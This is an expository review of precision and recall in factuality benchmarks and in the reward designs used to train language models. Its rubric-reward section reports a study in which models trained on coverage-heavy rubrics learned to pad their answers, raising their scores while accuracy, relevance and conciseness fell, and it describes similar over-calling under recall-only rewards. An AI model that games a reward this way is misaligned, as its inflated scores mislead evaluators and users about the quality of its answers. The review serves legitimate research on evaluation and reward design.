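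Cheng and colleagues warn that scoring models by accuracy on attempted questions encourages abstention, while scoring them by accuracy on all questions encourages guessing. In their test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions. It ranked 14th of 15 models by accuracy on all questions, at 16.0%, but seventh by accuracy on attempted questions, at 49.6%.

An empty answer can also get a perfect score. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measures the share of answers in which evidence supports every claim left after a system deletes doubtful ones. An answer with no claims left meets this condition, so the paper also reports the share of answers that still contain a claim and, among those, the share that evidence fully supports.

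Sometimes an empty answer is correct. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tests how well search systems find facts about African businesses. It treats an empty answer as a prediction that the information is unavailable, and checks that prediction. This method gives credit for honest abstentions but not evasive ones, but it works only if the evaluators know which questions have no answer.

A zero can also come from a fault in the scorer. Santillana found that when a service rate-limited requests, failed extractions could silently count as answers without claims. This reversed a ranking of models until he rescored the answers.

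### Recall without a complete list of facts

Claim counts and abstention rates measure how much a model wrote, but checking whether it included what mattered requires a measure of recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete list of expected facts infeasible for open questions. Like VeriScore, it instead uses a target K, which it describes as the number of facts a user wants. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by giving the model a list of claims to include. K is then the length of the list, and only claims on the list count toward recall.

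*Beyond Precision* objects to setting K based on how models behave, because the number of facts a good answer needs also depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the user wants to know. If K is fixed at 20 for all biographies, a perfect account of someone about whom only eight facts are known gets a recall of 0.4.

The constant K also depends on which models are compared. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in their answers, and Amatya and colleagues recalculated it for several groups of models. For biographies, K was 5 in a group that included five variants of FAITH and 29 for a single model scored alone. The same answers from the untrained model had an F1 of 0.442 with the lower K and 0.331 with the higher one. Adding models that write almost nothing can therefore make every other model look more complete.

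### Weighting facts by importance

*Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, replaces the constant with a separate list of facts for each question:

1. A retrieval system finds documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and Google Search for broader topics.
2. A language model extracts short facts from the documents, and a clustering step merges duplicates.
3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
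4. Another check determines whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact.

For a fact with relevance *r* and salience *s*, the importance weight is:

weight = α(*r* − 1)/4 + β(*s* − 1)/4

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Recall is then:

recall = total weight of the covered facts ÷ total weight of all facts on the list

The table uses the earlier example of a biography of Mary I that leaves out how she became queen. It gives invented ratings for four facts, with α and β both set to 1.

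| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She became queen | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| She regained her place in the succession | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| She lost her place in the succession | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| She was born in Greenwich | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A biography with only the last two facts has an unweighted recall of 0.5, but a weighted recall of 1.75/5.25, or 0.33. One with only the first two has a weighted recall of 0.67.

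The paper tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, on three sets of requests. The table gives the range across models, with every fact weighted equally.

| Requests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact (general topics) | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall, and that they cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list. The first conclusion holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

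Writing more was an inefficient way to raise recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini made about five and covered 42.6%. The Gemini model's precision was ten points lower.

The very low figures for biographies are probably due as much to the evidence as to the models. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 8.0% here. For the same model, Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% using web search and 14.0% using only the person's Wikipedia article. The two studies differed in people and methods, but a true claim always fails if the retrieved passages do not mention it. Recall has a similar weakness. The instructions for extracting facts call for something new or unusual and discourage general statements, so the list may contain details that a good short biography would omit. *Beyond Precision* acknowledges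 that missing or noisy documents can distort recall.

Recall may also be low simply because nobody asked the models to be complete. Santillana tested this by telling five models to state every supportable fact in their explanations of Formula 1 decisions. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Recall fell most for grok-4.3, from 0.84 to 0.27. The test used a single prompt in English, but it suggests that asking for completeness does not reliably raise recall.

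People can also write the lists. Cheng and colleagues had annotators list the relevant facts for each of about 1,500 questions about images and mark the essential ones. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contains no contradiction. If responses were judged on contradictions alone, GPT-5 mini would rank first of 15 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth. With coverage included, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first and GPT-5 mini fifth. The exact order is uncertain because the accuracy scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, but the coverage requirement changed this ranking much more than the adequacy check changed the FACTS Grounding ranking.

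Even when people make the lists, a language model decides which facts a response covers, and its coverage percentages correlated at only 0.64 with those of human raters. To convert the percentages to pass or fail, Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at half of the essential facts, so a response can pass with several missing.

### What each design catches

The table compares the three designs on four kinds of answer, assuming that the document or other evidence supports every claim.

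| Answer | Adequacy check | Claim count beside precision | Recall against a list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence | Fails, if the judges notice | Low count | Low |
| Detailed, but missing the main finding | Often passes | Normal count | Lower, if the finding is on the list |
| Mostly irrelevant facts | May fail | High count | Low |
| Short and complete | Passes | Low count | High |

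An adequacy check needs no list of facts, so evaluators can apply it to almost any request. But an answer that barely passes scores the same as one that covers everything, so adding detail to a passing answer doesn't raise its score.

Claim counts are easy to report because the scorer has already extracted the claims. They reveal extreme cases such as FAITH's three-word biographies, and abstention rates do the same for short questions. But neither figure is part of the precision score, so a ranking by precision alone still rewards the shortest answers.

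Only recall, measured against a list of expected facts, can show which fact is missing, and weighting the facts helps distinguish a serious omission from a minor one. The accuracy of recall depends on the list, which is expensive if people write it and unreliable if retrieval goes wrong. Precision must also be measured, because a model can cover more of the list by adding claims indiscriminately.

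A low claim count, unlike low recall, can mean either that an answer left out needed information or that the question called for a short answer. For example, one request in FACTS Grounding supplies a document about court rulings on medical marijuana and asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" Two claims may be all the user needs.

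## Rewarding the content a summary must include, and the padding this invites

A benchmark can report precision and recall separately, but a reward has to be a single number. Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between their entailment reward and ROUGESal instead of choosing a formula to combine them, and SARGO multiplied its factuality score by a coverage gate. Several later systems measure recall by testing what a second model can work out from a summary, or by checking an answer against a list of required points.

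### Reconstructing hidden parts of an agent's history

A language model working as an agent, for example on a programming task, builds up a long record of its actions and their results. Processing the whole record at every step takes a lot of compute, so many systems replace the older part with a summary. If the summary omits something, such as a restriction set by the user, the agent may no longer be able to look it up.

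Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small model with 2 billion parameters to write these summaries. They calculate its reward in four steps:

1. The model summarizes the older part of the record.
2. A program splits that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, reconstructs the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible.
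4. A language model compares each reconstructed block with the original. Precision *p* is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports, and recall *r* is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers.

The reward is then:

reward = average of (*p* + *r*) over the hidden blocks − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

Each term in the reward discourages a different shortcut. Recall penalizes omission, because the second model can't recover a test result that the summary leaves out unless the visible text reveals it. Precision penalizes false statements in the summary that the second model repeats. Recall alone would not penalize a summary for mixing false statements with true ones. The length penalty discourages copying the whole record, which would give perfect precision and recall.

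Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which makes the length penalty mild. A summary of the maximum length loses 0.1 from a score that can reach 2. Growing from half the maximum length to the full length lowers the score by 0.05, so the longer summary scores higher if precision and recall each rise by more than 2.5 percentage points. Training used no KL penalty, so keeping the summaries useful depended largely on the reward.

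The table compares SumOne with the full record and with two other versions of the same small model. DeepSearchQA tests web research, SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and LongMemEval-S consists of direct questions about long conversations.

| Memory | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summaries, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
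| Summaries, trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summaries, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the two agent benchmarks, SumOne scored 0.04 lower than the full record and cut costs by at least 75%. On LongMemEval-S it scored 0.30 lower, so the summaries still omitted many details that a reader might need to answer a direct question. Training on a judge's overall rating of the summary, with the same length penalty, made the model worse at this test than before training.

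Doubling λ to 0.2 lowered the DeepSearchQA score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the LongMemEval-S score from 0.47 to 0.38, because the model discarded useful information. At λ = 0.01, summaries became longer without a matching gain. Hiding a quarter or three-quarters of the blocks gave worse results than hiding half. Zhang and colleagues did not test the reward without precision or without recall, so only the reasoning above supports including both.

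Reconstruction also gives every hidden block equal weight, regardless of importance, so recovering part of an error log can earn as much reward as recovering the user's instructions.

### Rewarding information about a later task

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaxIM* that rewarding reconstruction of the text loses deeper information, such as what a user is trying to achieve. Their summarizer reads a scientific paper or a conversation in pieces and updates a summary of limited length as it goes. The reward depends on how well the summary predicts a target hidden from the summarizer, such as answers to questions about the paper or a description of what the user wants.

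A separate model, the critic, estimates the probability of the target with and without the summary:

sufficiency = average over the target's tokens of [log *q*(token | summary) − log *q*(token | no summary)]

Here *q* is the critic's probability for a token, given the target's earlier tokens. If the summary raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token contributes log 3, or about 1.1. Subtracting the second term keeps a summary from getting credit just because the target is easy to guess.

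Sufficiency does not compare the summary with its source, so a plausible invented detail can raise the score. Suppose a user asks about shoes for a first marathon. The summary might add that the user is worried about injury, which the user never mentioned. This addition would earn credit if the target description happens to include that worry.

Jeong and colleagues therefore add a consistency reward. The critic estimates how probable the new summary is given the previous summary and the latest text, then subtracts the estimate it makes without them. Unsupported text should be no more probable with the source than without it, so it earns nothing or loses reward. They chose not to score how well the summary predicts the source, because adding a false claim to true ones need not make the source harder to predict. SumOne does rely on reconstructing the source, so it needs precision as well as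 recall.

The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the reward. The task reward measures success at the end. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final summaries. In the last column, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point, and "insufficient information" earns 0.

| Reward | Contradicted claims, conversations | Supported claims, conversations | Contradicted claims, papers | Supported claims, papers | Score on papers |
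|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 7.04% | 23.1 | 0.65% | 47.3 | 54.4% |
| Task, sufficiency | 6.48% | 22.0 | 0.56% | 49.9 | 51.5% |
| Sufficiency, consistency | 10.53% | 20.5 | 0.78% | 63.4 | 50.3% |
| All three | 4.27% | 40.3 | 1.06% | 54.0 | 66.4% |

In conversations, the source contradicted 6.48% of claims without the consistency reward and 4.27% with it. This is weak evidence that rewarding sufficiency leads to invention, because the rate was even higher with the task reward alone, and because on scientific papers contradictions were more common with the consistency reward than without it.

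The percentages also depend on how much the model wrote. Going by the averages, a conversation summary contained roughly 1.6 contradicted claims without the consistency reward and 1.9 with it. The percentage contradicted fell because the number of supported claims nearly doubled.

The benefit to the task is clearer, as adding consistency raised the score on papers by 15 points. The model trained without the task reward kept more supported claims about papers than any other but scored lowest, so evidently many of those claims were of little use for the questions.

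### A checklist of facts the model can already state

For an open question with no source document, a list of every important fact would include many that the model doesn't know. Rewarding the model for covering those could encourage it to guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with a checklist drawn from the model's own answers:

1. The starting model answers each question eight times.
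2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia.
4. The checklist keeps the supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items.

During training, each item on the checklist counts as correct, contradicted or missing. Checklist recall is the share of all items that the answer gets right, and checklist precision is the share of the items it mentions that it gets right. If an answer states 10 of 20 items correctly, contradicts 2 and omits 8, its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 0.83.

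The checklist cannot catch an invented claim about something it doesn't cover, so a separate truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, plus smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

The researchers tried several sets of weights with Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns below are for LongWiki, a set of questions on Wikipedia topics, where recall depends on a target of 32 supported claims instead of the checklist. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's LongFact answers over the starting model's.

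| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision but cut recall by almost half. Rewarding checklist coverage alone slightly increased recall and slightly reduced precision. Weighting the two equally raised precision by nearly 12 points without reducing recall. But the checklist leaves out any fact that the starting model failed to state in eight attempts, so an answer can cover the whole checklist and still be incomplete for a reader.

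### Rubrics that mostly reward coverage

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A criterion for a medical question might be that the answer lists at least three symptoms. In rubric-based training, a language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions with such rubrics. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

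Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are the cause, because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight is on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% is on errors or unwanted content. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for required content, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for errors and unwanted content than before. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but they cannot list every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded.

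A more accurate verifier reduced the problem but did not remove it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just mentioned the topic. The stronger verifier made fewer such mistakes, but the rubric still put little weight on padding.

The size of the preference for the starting model is less certain. The judges' instructions said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer, which favors the starting model. The study also had no human readers compare the answers. However, the judges rated conciseness separately, and a drop of almost three points is hard to attribute to the wording of one instruction.

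Rewarding recall alone has a similar effect when the output is a set of actions. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model trained only on recall made 18.33 calls to chemistry tools per question, although the reference solutions needed 3.15. *LongRLVR* (2026) avoids using plain recall to reward the selection of passages from a long document, because a model could earn full marks by selecting every passage.

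### Adding precision to a rubric reward

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, introduced a reward called FORK that counts a sentence towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, discarding greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the model identifies the units that contribute to it. These units share one point of credit equally.
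3. A unit is necessary if its total credit from all criteria reaches a threshold, which the model sets for that answer.
4. The model checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests, and recall is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward is their harmonic mean, F1, or a version that gives recall somewhat more weight.

If three sentences all advise the reader to see a doctor, each gets a third of a point. A sentence that meets two criteria by itself gets two points. Repetition therefore makes each copy less likely to count as necessary, and each sentence that doesn't count lowers precision.

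Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the medical questions. The win rate below is against the starting model, according to GPT-5.4.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
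| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Rewarding coverage alone nearly quadrupled the length of the answers and almost halved their precision. In one example, a user asked whether allergies could cause a cough. The model answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then began again several times, recommending the same three antihistamines in four places before the text was cut off.

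FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long. With more weight on recall, it matched the coverage reward's recall of 35.8% and still had a precision of 49.0%. On science questions, where coverage training had lengthened answers less, a version of FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%, while recall fell by one point.

Adding two general criteria to the rubric, one against padding and one against errors, had little effect. This may be because each rubric contains about 26 criteria, so two more have limited influence. The two criteria also apply to the answer as a whole, so once an answer has failed them, more padding does not lower its reward. Under FORK, every unnecessary sentence lowers the reward.

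The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, then repeated the test with a different set. Under the second set, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but that of a variant with another precision measure rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues did not report the coverage reward's result under the second set, so it is unclear how badly it would have done.

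The rubric also determines what counts as "necessary", so a useful warning is treated as padding if no criterion mentions it. The model that graded the answers during training agreed only moderately with stronger models on which units were necessary (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.70 for correctness).

### Letting the user set the level of factuality

A developer can set a minimum for either precision or recall and maximize the other, instead of rewarding both together. In *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user states what share of an answer must be correct, and the model should then include as much information as it can while meeting that requirement.

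Mistral-7B was trained on edited examples of its own biographies, without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 split each biography into facts, and Mistral estimated its confidence in each one. The least certain facts were then removed until the share of correct facts reached the required level, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a paragraph. Repeating this for ten levels taught the model how much to leave out for each request.

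The table shows how many biographies of 183 new people met the requested level.

| Required share of correct facts | Request ignored | Request in prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed the requested level. The model did best at the strictest setting, probably because it cut the most there. Gong and colleagues also report more information at a given level of factuality, but they count every fact, right or wrong. Users can adjust the model's setting, but it lacks the statistical guarantee of Mohri and Hashimoto's system.

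### Sums, products and constraints

SumOne and the checklist reward combine the aims by adding their scores, FORK uses a harmonic mean, and *Factuality on Demand* sets a constraint. To compare these methods, suppose a source has 10 key facts. A useful summary makes 8 claims, of which 6 are key facts and 2 are wrong, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. A vague summary makes one true claim that states no key fact, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.

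| Rule | Useful summary | Vague summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sum, 75% weight on precision | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Recall, if precision is at least 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Recall, if precision is at least 0.8 | rejected | 0 |

With a weighted sum, the vague summary scores higher than the useful one once precision has more than about 71% of the weight. Too much weight on recall rewards padding instead. Suppose a third summary covers all 10 key facts, but only a tenth of its sentences are correct and necessary. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1, so with 75% of the weight on recall it scores 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the useful summary. The padded summary's F1 is only 0.18.

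Even an equally weighted sum of precision and recall lets a gain in one offset an equal loss in the other. F1 is more sensitive to whichever is lower. At precision P and recall R, a small increase in recall raises F1 by (P/R)² times as much as the same increase in precision.

Ryu and colleagues tested this difference by training a model on the plain average of precision and recall. It reached a precision of 55.3% but a recall of only 26.2%, compared with 53.2% and 32.5% for the model trained on F1. At the first model's scores, another point of recall would have raised F1 about 4.5 times as much as another point of precision. That model also scored slightly lower on the average itself, 40.8% against 42.9%, so training on the average may have led to easy gains in precision and then stalled.

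Adding two scores is less risky when they tend to fall together. In SumOne, a vague summary makes the second model guess at the hidden text, which lowers both precision and recall. The checklist reward's scores are not linked in this way, and its results depended heavily on the weights. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) avoid weights by training only on pairs in which one summary scores higher on every metric. Their metrics all measure consistency, but the same filter could be applied to precision and recall.

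Early in training, every sampled answer may score zero on one measure. A product or harmonic mean then gives every answer zero reward, whereas a sum still gives more to answers that score higher on the other measure.

A constraint makes the developer's priority explicit, but it can reject a good summary that narrowly misses the limit while accepting an empty one, as the last row of the table shows. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) combines a constraint with F1 for notes on conversations between doctors and patients. In one version, a note with an F1 below 0.6 receives no reward. An empty note cannot reach that score, and the researchers report similar final results with less training.

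None of these rules can penalize padding that doesn't lower the precision score. If precision counted every true statement as correct, a summary with all 10 key facts and 90 irrelevant truths would score 1 for both precision and recall, and therefore 1 under every rule in the table.
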